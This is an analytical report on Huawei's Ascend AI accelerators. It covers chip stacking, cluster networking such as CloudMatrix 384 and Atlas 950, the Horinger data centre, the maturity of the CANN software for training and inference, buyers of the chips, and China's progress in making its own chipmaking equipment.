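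TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University as saying that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control bonders for single dies, and that this led Huawei to bond whole wafers. But China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch company that sells such bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. This suggests that the controls are less strict than Yang says, though some of the increase may have come from Besi's other packaging machines.

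The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash chips, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026. If governments restricted foreign bonders, the restrictions would slow Huawei most when it moves to three or more layers, because those need more copper columns and therefore more of the equipment that is already restricted.

### Other designs for older nodes

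Some Chinese researchers want to use even older processes and gain speed by moving less data. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed bonding 14 nm logic directly to 18 nm DRAM. Wei said the proposed design would perform 120 trillion operations per second, with an efficiency of 2 trillion operations per second per watt. Even if these are 16-bit operations, the speed would be about an eighth of an Nvidia H100's.

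The idea works on a small scale. In *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm² 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding* (2022), Niu and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, described a 55 nm logic die bonded to a 25 nm DRAM die. The stacked chip ran parts of a recommendation system at 184 queries per second per watt. Capacity is the main obstacle to using such chips for large language models. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 0.3 gigabits per mm² in recent CXMT memory, so one layer covering an 800 mm² die would hold at most about 30 GB, compared with 144 GB in the Ascend 950DT. A competitive chip would need several layers of DRAM or a second, slower memory beside it.

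Analogue chips avoid moving data by calculating inside the memory. Each cell stores a number as an electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, giving the sum of many multiplications in one step. Small electrical errors normally make the results imprecise. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving* (2025) describes how Sun Zhong's group at Peking University reduced these errors by repeatedly calculating and correcting an approximate answer. The group used 40 nm-class chips to solve equations with 16-by-16 tables of numbers to 24-bit precision. The widely reported thousandfold advantage over digital processors is a projection for larger circuits. Language models multiply tables with thousands of rows and columns rather than solving equations with them.

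Photonic chips calculate with light. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen et al., 2023) describes a Tsinghua University chip that combines an optical element with electronics made at 180 nm. Its measured speed was equivalent to 4,600 trillion operations per second, more than the Ascend 950's peak. But over 99% of those operations took place as light passed through a fixed pattern, which the user cannot reload with a new model's parameters. The chip sorted simple images, and was 82% accurate at sorting photographs into three categories. An accelerator for language models has to load billions of parameters and change what it calculates from one layer to the next, which neither the analogue nor the photonic prototype has done.

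## Connecting thousands of weaker chips

Huawei doesn't expect to stack the logic of its AI chips before about 2030. Until then, it makes up for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 accelerators, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. A system this large can outperform a smaller one with better chips, but it uses far more electricity and depends heavily on its network.

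### Splitting a model across chips

DeepSeek's language model R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of at least six Ascend 910Cs, and serving many users quickly takes far more chips than that. Engineers can divide the work in several ways, which create very different amounts of traffic. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper on network design, analysed the training of an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters:

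| Split | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results within each layer | 52.9% |
| Sequence | Part of a long text | Data that relate the parts of the text | 44.1% |
| Expert | Some of the model's experts | Tokens and the experts' results | 1.5% |
| Data | A full copy of the model and some of the examples | Corrections to the parameters, once per training step | 1.3% |
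| Pipeline | A few successive layers | Results for the next group of layers | 0.1% |

Tensor and sequence splits cause 97% of the traffic because the chips must exchange results inside every layer, so engineers keep those chips close together. Chips that hold separate copies of the model communicate much less and can be far apart.

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and each token uses only a few of them. About 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters therefore work on any one token. If every expert has its own die, a layer works as follows:

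1. A small router on the token's home die picks eight experts.
2. The home die sends each of them the token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers. At one byte per number plus some overhead, each message takes 7.5 KB.
3. Each expert does its calculation and returns 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, or 14 KB.
4. The home die combines the results and goes on to the next layer.

That adds up to 172 KB per layer, or about 10 MB per token over R1's 58 expert layers. A chip that generates 2,000 tokens a second sends about 20 GB a second on average, which is well within the capacity of a modern link. But each layer has to wait for the one before it, so every exchange must finish in a fraction of a millisecond. Expert traffic matters far more here than in the table because Huawei doesn't use tensor splitting when it generates R1's answers.

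### Inside CloudMatrix 384

Twelve of CloudMatrix's sixteen racks hold its 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910Cs and four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. The other four racks hold only network switches. Copper cables carry traffic within a rack, and optical fibres carry it between racks. At the speeds these links run, signals in copper weaken after about a metre, according to the trade article *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Nvidia avoids the problem by packing its 72 chips into one rack. Huawei's optical links reach further, but they need parts that convert electrical signals to light and back, which use power and can fail.

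Each of the 48 servers has seven switch chips, and each switch chip has 16 links to the central switches. These 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links fill all 48 ports on each of the 112 central switch chips. The links out of a server can carry as much data as its accelerators can send. This makes the network non-blocking, which means that all 384 accelerators can each send and receive about 400 GB/s at the same time, provided they don't overload one recipient. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that sending data to another server reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

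Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, tested R1 on 256 of the 384 chips. They used 96 chips to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Each of the 320 dies in those 160 chips held one expert. They allowed at most 50 milliseconds per answer token and compared their results with published ones for Nvidia's H100 and H800, the version of the H100 made for China.

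| System | Prompt tokens per second per chip | Answer tokens per second per chip | Time per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | About 50 ms |
| DeepSeek's benchmark, H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 | About 50 ms |
| SGLang software, H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | About 56 ms |

The 910C outperformed DeepSeek's live service, which has to handle uneven demand, but generated 16% fewer answer tokens than DeepSeek's benchmark. The paper's abstract gives a higher prompt speed of 6,688 tokens per second, assuming a perfectly even load on the experts. The H100 reaches 7,417 under the same assumption.

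Zuo and colleagues emphasise output per unit of peak computing speed, on which the 910C beats both Nvidia chips. This measure favours chips with low peak speeds, because generating answers depends largely on memory bandwidth. The 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as the H800, at 3.2 TB/s compared with about 3.35. For each TB/s of bandwidth, the H800 generated 694 tokens a second in DeepSeek's benchmark and the 910C generated 607.

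The network did help. Sending tokens to experts on 256 dies and collecting the results took 0.30 milliseconds per layer, compared with 0.55 on 256 H800s. Over 58 layers, that comes to about 17 milliseconds instead of 32, a large difference when the limit is 50. However, software can hide part of the delay by running other calculations at the same time. CloudMatrix also stores the results of earlier prompts in a shared memory pool. Fetching them over the fast network instead of the ordinary data-centre network raised prompt throughput by up to 52%.

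The H100 and H800 systems were eight-chip servers with slower links between them, so the test doesn't show how CloudMatrix compares with Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Throughput also falls sharply when users want faster answers. With a limit of 15 milliseconds per token, each 910C generated only 538 tokens a second.

### A hierarchy for 8,192 chips

Epoch AI says Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips. The UB-Mesh design gives nearby chips fast direct links and distant chips slower, shared ones.

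A rack holds 64 chips, with eight on each of its eight boards. Every chip links directly to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. It can reach the remaining 49 through one intermediate chip. Sixteen racks in a four-by-four grid form a pod of 1,024 chips, and each rack links directly to the others in its row and column. Large switches join eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips.

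Liao and colleagues calculate that this uses 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network, while training runs at most 7% slower. The performance figure comes from Huawei's own simulator, which its engineers checked against prototype hardware. The simulated mixture-of-experts models had only 16 or 32 experts. A model like R1, with 256 experts per layer, could send much more of its traffic to distant chips, so the 7% figure may not apply to it.

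Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD uses this kind of hierarchy to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but that is the total over all its links. The paper gives each chip 72 lanes, while a whole rack has 1,024 lanes to the outside, or 16 per chip. Links to six neighbouring racks take up 768 of these. That appears to leave 256 lanes per rack, or four per chip, for the other pods. If 72 lanes carry 1 TB/s, the shares are:

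| Destination | Lanes per chip | Data rate per chip when all chips send |
|---|---|---|
| All destinations together | 72 | 1,000 GB/s |
| Other racks | 16 | About 220 GB/s |
| Other pods | 4 | About 56 GB/s |

A chip could send data faster when others leave their lanes idle. But when every chip sends data to distant pods, each would get much less than the 400 GB/s available in the older CloudMatrix. The real Atlas 950 may do better or worse, since 陶 reports optical switches between its cabinets, whereas the paper's design uses copper cables between neighbouring racks.

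Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between pairs of chips or the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how well the system would run a model whose experts are spread over all eight pods. The system should work best when software keeps the heaviest traffic within a rack.

### Whether the Atlas 950 has shipped

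Huawei scheduled the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026. In July it exhibited a 1,024-chip version in Shanghai, an eighth of the maximum size. In September it announced that its cloud service would offer Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

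Neither date proves delivery of the full system, because a cloud service can run on much smaller clusters. Judging by its cost, the 950DT cluster that started up in mid-November has at most about 4,000 cards. Huawei says SuperPoDs with the 950 are in commercial use, but as of early December there was no public confirmation that a customer had received one with 8,192 chips.

Huawei has announced the successor, which connects up to 15,488 Ascend 960s. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that Huawei designed it for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. The system uses near-packaged optics, which place the parts that convert signals to light right beside the chip's package. This shortens the copper path, which reduces the power needed to send data. Shilov gives the system's speed as 120 EFLOPS, or 120,000 PFLOPS. That matches 15,488 chips at the 960PR's 4-bit speed, so its 8-bit speed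 would be about a quarter of that.

### CloudMatrix and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

People usually compare CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The computing speeds in the table come from Fanatical Futurist's *Huawei’s new AI accelerators smash Nvidia but are huge energy hogs* (2025), and the power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. The total memory and link speeds are the speeds per chip multiplied by the number of chips.

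| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit computing speed | About 300 PFLOPS | About 180 PFLOPS |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Total link speed, each way | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| 16-bit computing speed per watt | 0.54 TFLOPS | 1.24 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | 2.2 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

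CloudMatrix is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack but draws 3.9 times as much power, so Nvidia's rack does 2.3 times as much arithmetic per watt. Nvidia's advantage per watt is smaller, at 1.8 times, for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as generating answers. It is larger for models that use 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell supports and the 910C doesn't. Nvidia claims that its next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

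More chips also mean more failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia chips, the work was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 72-chip rack would be interrupted about once a month, CloudMatrix every five days and an 8,192-chip system every six hours. Huawei hasn't published comparable figures for its Ascend chips, which may fail more or less often than Nvidia's. But matching the 16-bit speed of 72 Blackwells takes about 230 of Huawei's 910Cs, so the 910C would have to be about three times as reliable as the Blackwell to give the same rate of interruptions for the same computing power.

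Links also fail. Liao and colleagues give the example of a link that fails once every five years on average. At that rate, CloudMatrix would lose one of the 5,376 links between its servers and central switches about every eight hours. This need not stop a job, because each server has 112 such links and can send its data over the others. For failed chips, the UB-Mesh design adds a 65th chip to each rack, which takes over when one of the other 64 breaks.

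### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of these systems in use. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's capacity from satellite images. They used the size and number of cooling units to work out how much power the computers in each building could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales in the months before each building opened.

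They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs were in operation, enough 910Cs for roughly 270 CloudMatrix systems. Together the chips provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts that site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger's capacity about 5.5% as large. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

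Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a regularly updated profile of the site, estimates that the computers draw 170 MW and that the site cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects another building full of 910Cs to open in December 2026 and one with Ascend 950DTs in early 2028. The 950DT building would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and use 135 MW. That is 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 476 at the site today. The 950DT has faster memory than the 910C and supports 4-bit numbers, but on these estimates it does less 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

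### When cheap electricity helps

Electricity is a small part of Horinger's costs. Prices in some Chinese regions fell to $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, from a national average of $90.70 in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At $56, running 170 MW of computers all year costs about $83 million, not counting cooling. If Huawei writes off the $6.4 billion over five years, the site and its equipment cost $1.28 billion a year. Chips 2.3 times as efficient would save about $47 million a year in electricity, less than 4% of that annual cost. Inefficient chips therefore don't make such a data centre uneconomic, even at the higher 2022 price.

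Subsidies can remove the remaining disadvantage for some buyers. Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that authorities cut some data centres' power bills by up to half, and that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less efficient than Nvidia's H20. A chip that is 50% less efficient needs twice the electricity for the same work, so paying half the price cancels the difference. Electricity would have to be 57% cheaper to cancel the 2.3-fold efficiency advantage of Nvidia's GB200.

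Cheap electricity helps most when an operator has spare chips and its main problem is the cost of running them. It also makes Huawei's network design more practical. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that a country with plenty of power can spread its chips over more racks and connect them with optical links. According to SemiAnalysis, China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to the total capacity of the American grid. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this growth could help China narrow the gap in AI.

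Cheaper electricity lowers the cost of running the accelerators Huawei already has, but it can't make up for Chinese factories producing too few of them. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take about 3.1 GW and 1.9 million 910Cs. China could probably supply the power, but Cottier and Bye put total sales of the 910C at only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

Efficiency matters more where the grid limits a site's power. With 170 MW, Nvidia's GB200 racks would provide about 210,000 H100-equivalents, 2.6 times as many as Horinger has. Extra power also does little to speed up each answer. Operators can add chips to serve more people at once, but each token still has to pass through every layer in turn, and the chips have to exchange data at nearly every layer.

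## Software, training runs and users

Huawei's software for Ascend chips works much better for running finished models than for training new ones. Chinese companies buy the chips anyway, partly because they can't easily buy Nvidia's.

### From model to chip

Developers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where they can write "multiply these two tables" without knowing anything about the chip. Several layers of software then turn that line into instructions for an accelerator. On Ascend, all the layers below the framework are part of CANN. The Ascend column in the table follows Yu (2026), *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, an account of practical experience from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

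| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Compiler | Plans the order of operations and merges small ones | Several, including one built into PyTorch | CANN's graph compiler |
| Kernels | Carry out each operation on the chip | CUDA libraries | CANN's operator library, or kernels that customers write in AscendC |
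| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime | Reserves memory and starts kernels | CUDA runtime | CANN's runtime |

Much of the speed depends on the kernels. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend, describes a typical Ascend core as having one unit that multiplies matrices and two that process vectors, or lists of numbers. The vector units can use only data in a small local store, which may hold 192 KB, or about 98,000 16-bit numbers. A kernel therefore has to cut a large table into pieces, fetch each piece, do the calculation and write back the result. A good kernel fetches the next piece while the units work on the current one, which reduces the time they sit idle.

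Merging kernels also saves time. If one kernel multiplies and another adds, the intermediate result goes to main memory and back, while a merged kernel keeps it in the local store. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch can generate merged kernels automatically. Yu found no equivalent for serving models on Ascend, so operations that Huawei's library doesn't cover run one at a time.

### Measuring utilisation

Engineers measure the combined effect of all this software with model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, defines it as follows:

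MFU = operations per second that the model's own arithmetic uses / peak operations per second of all the chips

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter that the token uses, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also applies this rule.

Suppose 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with a peak of 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, train a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Training on each token takes 600 billion operations. If the cluster processes 400,000 tokens a second, it does 240,000 trillion useful operations a second out of a possible 800,000 trillion, so its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 30%. Raising that to 45% would speed up training as much as adding 500 chips. Better software is especially valuable to Huawei because it lacks the memory to build as many chips as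 it can sell.

### CANN and outside developers

Huawei released CANN in 2018, eleven years after Nvidia released CUDA. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that most software for running large models was tuned for CUDA, so Huawei had to adapt it at its own expense. Tom's Hardware puts the number of CANN developers at more than four million but considers its user base far smaller than CUDA's.

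In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source. A month later it promised to publish most of the code by the end of the year, though for the compiler it promised only open interfaces. It has also released training code for its own models, including the pre-training and reinforcement-learning code reported in TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

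Yu's experience in 2026 shows why outside developers want the source code. To get two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash working on 16 older Ascend 910 chips, Yu had to patch Huawei's serving software in twelve places. One fault silently corrupted the model's calculations when Yu split its layers between two groups of chips. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell at six.

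Under heavy load, the chips also stopped with memory errors from inside compiled kernels. Yu couldn't trace these errors and instead set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Both models eventually gave correct results. Yu chose unusually demanding models and expects later software to fix several faults, but a company without similar engineers might have given up.

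Huawei says the Ascend 950's vector units support two programming styles, SIMD and SIMT. Earlier Ascends use SIMD, in which one instruction acts on a whole block of neighbouring numbers. CUDA uses SIMT, in which the programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs thousands of threads that can each fetch data from a different address. This is much more convenient when the data are scattered in memory. Huawei also says the 950 can read memory in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512. When a program needs only 128 bytes from a block, the older chips waste three-quarters of what they read.

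Programmers still have to translate their CUDA code, but kernels written for threads should need less redesign. The change matters most for newer models with sparse attention, which read scattered data because they use only selected parts of a long text.

### Pre-training on Ascend

Pre-training is the most demanding test of a chip and its software. The model starts with random parameters and learns by predicting text, usually trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning and other post-training start from a pre-trained model and usually need far less data. Inference, which is running a trained model, doesn't change its parameters.

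Training also takes much more memory than inference. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the corrections and their running averages, while inference may need only one. At those rates, training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would take 25.6 TB, the combined memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs, while 13 could hold the parameters alone for inference.

| Model | Work done on Ascend | Chips | Parameters (used per token) | MFU |
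|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, Huawei, 2025 | Full training | 8,192 | 135 billion (all) | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei, 2025 | Full training | About 6,000 | 718 billion (39 billion) | 30% |
| Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom, 2026 | Full training | 8,192 | 285 billion (about 17 billion) | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | Post-training by a Shenzhen institute | About 1,000 | 1.6 trillion | 34% |

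Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes pre-training on 13.2 trillion tokens. The engineers divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips and sent 16 small batches through them in each training step. With simple scheduling, each group would be idle for 7 of every 23 time slots, or 30% of the time, waiting for work or for the others to finish. They split each group's layers into six portions and interleaved them, which reduced the idle time to 7 / (7 + 6 × 16), or about 6.8%.

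This brought MFU to 43%, and merged kernels and other changes raised it above 52%. If each chip has a peak of 350 trillion operations per second, the whole run would take about 100 days at 43% and 83 days at 52%. Pangu Ultra needed about 29% as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, so it was a substantial run but well below the largest of its time.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because different tokens go to different experts. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a starting model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 18.9%. The steps below are calculated from the relative gains the paper reports.

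| Change, added to those above it | MFU |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recalculating some intermediate results, or moving them to other memory, to save space | 21.9% |
| Calculating while data travel between chips | 24.3% |
| Sending instructions from the ordinary processors faster | 28.2% |
| Merging kernels | 30.0% |

The 30% figure may be too high. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. Under the six-operation rule, that is about 57 trillion operations per second per chip, or 14% to 19% of the 910B's peak. Huawei's engineers must have counted more operations per token or assumed a lower peak, so MFU figures from different teams are hard to compare.

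Huawei also designed the model to suit its chips. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 combinations of layers, experts and table sizes, and favoured sizes that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks the matrix unit multiplies. In Huawei's own tests, the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. An outside laboratory may not want to design its next model around Ascend chips.

China Telecom, a state-owned operator, pre-trained Xing4.1-Preview on 910Cs with MindSpore and without any Nvidia chips, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the 910C. The Chinese developer Zhipu says it also trained its image generator, GLM-Image, on Ascend. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026)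 reports that other laboratories, including the delivery company Meituan with its LongCat-2.0-Preview, are trying out Chinese chips for earlier stages of training. These examples show that Ascend can handle pre-training, but none of them is the flagship model of a leading Chinese laboratory.

### Post-training DeepSeek's largest model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the table, was already pre-trained when the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained it to turn business problems such as scheduling into mathematical ones. The institute used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). IT之家 lists Huawei teams among the institute's partners.

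The institute's report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives unusually detailed measurements. With publicly available software, MFU was only 11.7%. Communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Traffic between experts accounted for less than 8%, which the report attributes to CloudMatrix's fast links.

The sparse attention kernels caused another delay. They took about a quarter of the calculation time, but the vector units spent under 10% of that time on arithmetic. They spent most of the rest finding and moving scattered data, which is the kind of work Huawei added SIMT to the 950 to handle. After the institute reorganised the work and rewrote important kernels, partly with an AI agent, MFU rose to 34.2%.

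Nvidia's chips can do more work than Huawei's at a lower MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, or about 470 trillion operations per second per chip. Huawei's 910C does about 270 trillion at 34.2%.

### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek first tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei had already published results from training its Pangu models on Ascend, so the chips could clearly support a long run. The more likely obstacles were DeepSeek's different model design and software that Huawei had tested mainly on its own models.

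DeepSeek concentrated on inference for V4, which it released in April 2026. It gave Huawei early access to optimise the model but did not offer this to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's systems could run V4 on the day of its release, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their clouds within hours. But in September The Straits Times still described DeepSeek as relying largely on American chips for training.

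In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on Ascend chips in its live service. DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were already carrying substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

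Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer and then received about 138 tokens a second, or one every 7 milliseconds. Huawei's main CloudMatrix test took 50 milliseconds per token, though the models and chips differ.

The short wait depended heavily on caching. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the input in earlier requests, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per request. This much reuse is realistic for AI agents, which repeatedly send the same long history, but a user who submits a new book would wait longer.

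叶 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* that DeepSeek also put revenue at 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT card that costs 250,000 yuan would generate revenue equal to its price in about three months of continuous use. DeepSeek must also pay for electricity, networks, buildings and staff, and demand varies during the day. Even so, the figure suggests that Ascend can be commercially attractive for inference.

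DeepSeek obtained far better results than Yu, who used older chips and a single server. DeepSeek also worked closely with Huawei and had engineers who write their own kernels. Other users can benefit from some of that work through the published code. However, Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute, quoted in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), says DeepSeek has not fully released the parts that manage the shared cache, handle prompts separately from answers and balance the load between copies of the model.

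### Who buys Ascend chips

Large technology companies are the main commercial customers for Huawei's AI processors. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from the processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These companies need chips to run models for a fast-growing number of users. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

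State buyers have less choice. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. China Telecom and similar companies must also follow the broader instruction to move to domestic suppliers by 2027.

Foreign customers matter little so far. Huawei explored selling its chips in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, but then shelved the foreign rollout to serve buyers at home. It now offers customers abroad computing time on Ascend 950s through its cloud service, so it can still win foreign users without shipping scarce hardware.

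There is little evidence that China's military uses Huawei's AI chips. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a Georgetown University study of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, and found no orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had examined several hundred more recent military tenders and seen more contractors claiming to use only domestic hardware such as Huawei's AI chips. These claims suggest that the military is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, but they don't show how many it has received or how it uses them.

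### Does forced use improve the software?

Epoch AI argues that CANN could improve in the way CUDA did. Nvidia's most demanding customers push its chips to their limits and find weaknesses, which Nvidia then fixes in its software or its next chip. Export controls and the chip shortage now give Chinese laboratories a strong reason to do the same for Huawei. They may share more than their American competitors, because many publish their models.

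Work on V4-Pro almost tripled its training speed on the same type of chip, and DeepSeek has published code that other Ascend users can adopt. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It also reports that the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its M4 model and said that a redesign had made the model 55 times as efficient in two months. Shortages clearly encourage optimisation, though better model designs can also improve performance on Nvidia's chips.

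Rising sales are weaker evidence of better software, because most buyers can't freely choose Nvidia. Laboratories that can still get Nvidia chips tend to use them for training. Analysts told AP (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026) that training in China still often relies on American chips. Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026) describes Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training. The Straits Times reports that some of Nvidia's best chips are still smuggled into China in modest quantities.

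This division of labour also limits what Huawei can learn from its customers. Zhong points out that moving inference to domestic chips frees a laboratory's most powerful chips for training the next models. That makes sense for a laboratory with both kinds of chip, but Huawei then hears mostly about problems with inference. CANN is therefore likely to improve faster for inference than for pre-training. If a leading laboratory chose Ascend to pre-train its flagship model while it could still get enough Nvidia chips, that would be much better evidence that CANN is catching up.

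## Chinese-made chipmaking machines and foreign servicing

Huawei's chips depend on the machines in SMIC's factories, many of which are foreign-made. Chinese companies now sell alternatives for most steps in chipmaking, but they have not yet replaced the immersion DUV machines that print the finest layers. Those machines need regular servicing from the foreign companies that built them. A bill in the US Congress could stop that servicing.

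### Which imports local machines have replaced

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition. Press estimates from early 2026 put the domestic share of China's equipment purchases at about 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. For etching and deposition, the share was above 40%.

| Machine type | What it does | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Progress in replacing imports |
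|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Removes material to transfer a pattern | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Over 40%; in use on mature lines, with trials at 7 nm |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, Piotech | Over 40%; strongest on mature lines |
| Ion implantation | Fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Kingstone, Naura | Early; mostly mature lines |
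| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse, SiCarrier | Early; heavy dependence on imports |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | Dry machines on mature lines; immersion machines in trials |

A factory can try a Chinese-made etcher with little risk because it owns many etchers. Engineers can assign the new one a single step and compare its results with those of a foreign machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that SMIC was testing Naura's etchers on a 7 nm line after they had succeeded at 14 nm. Multipatterning also increases demand for machines from Naura and other Chinese toolmakers.

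A shortage of inspection machines was already holding back SMIC's yields in early 2025, so progress in making them matters more for Huawei than the small size of their market suggests.

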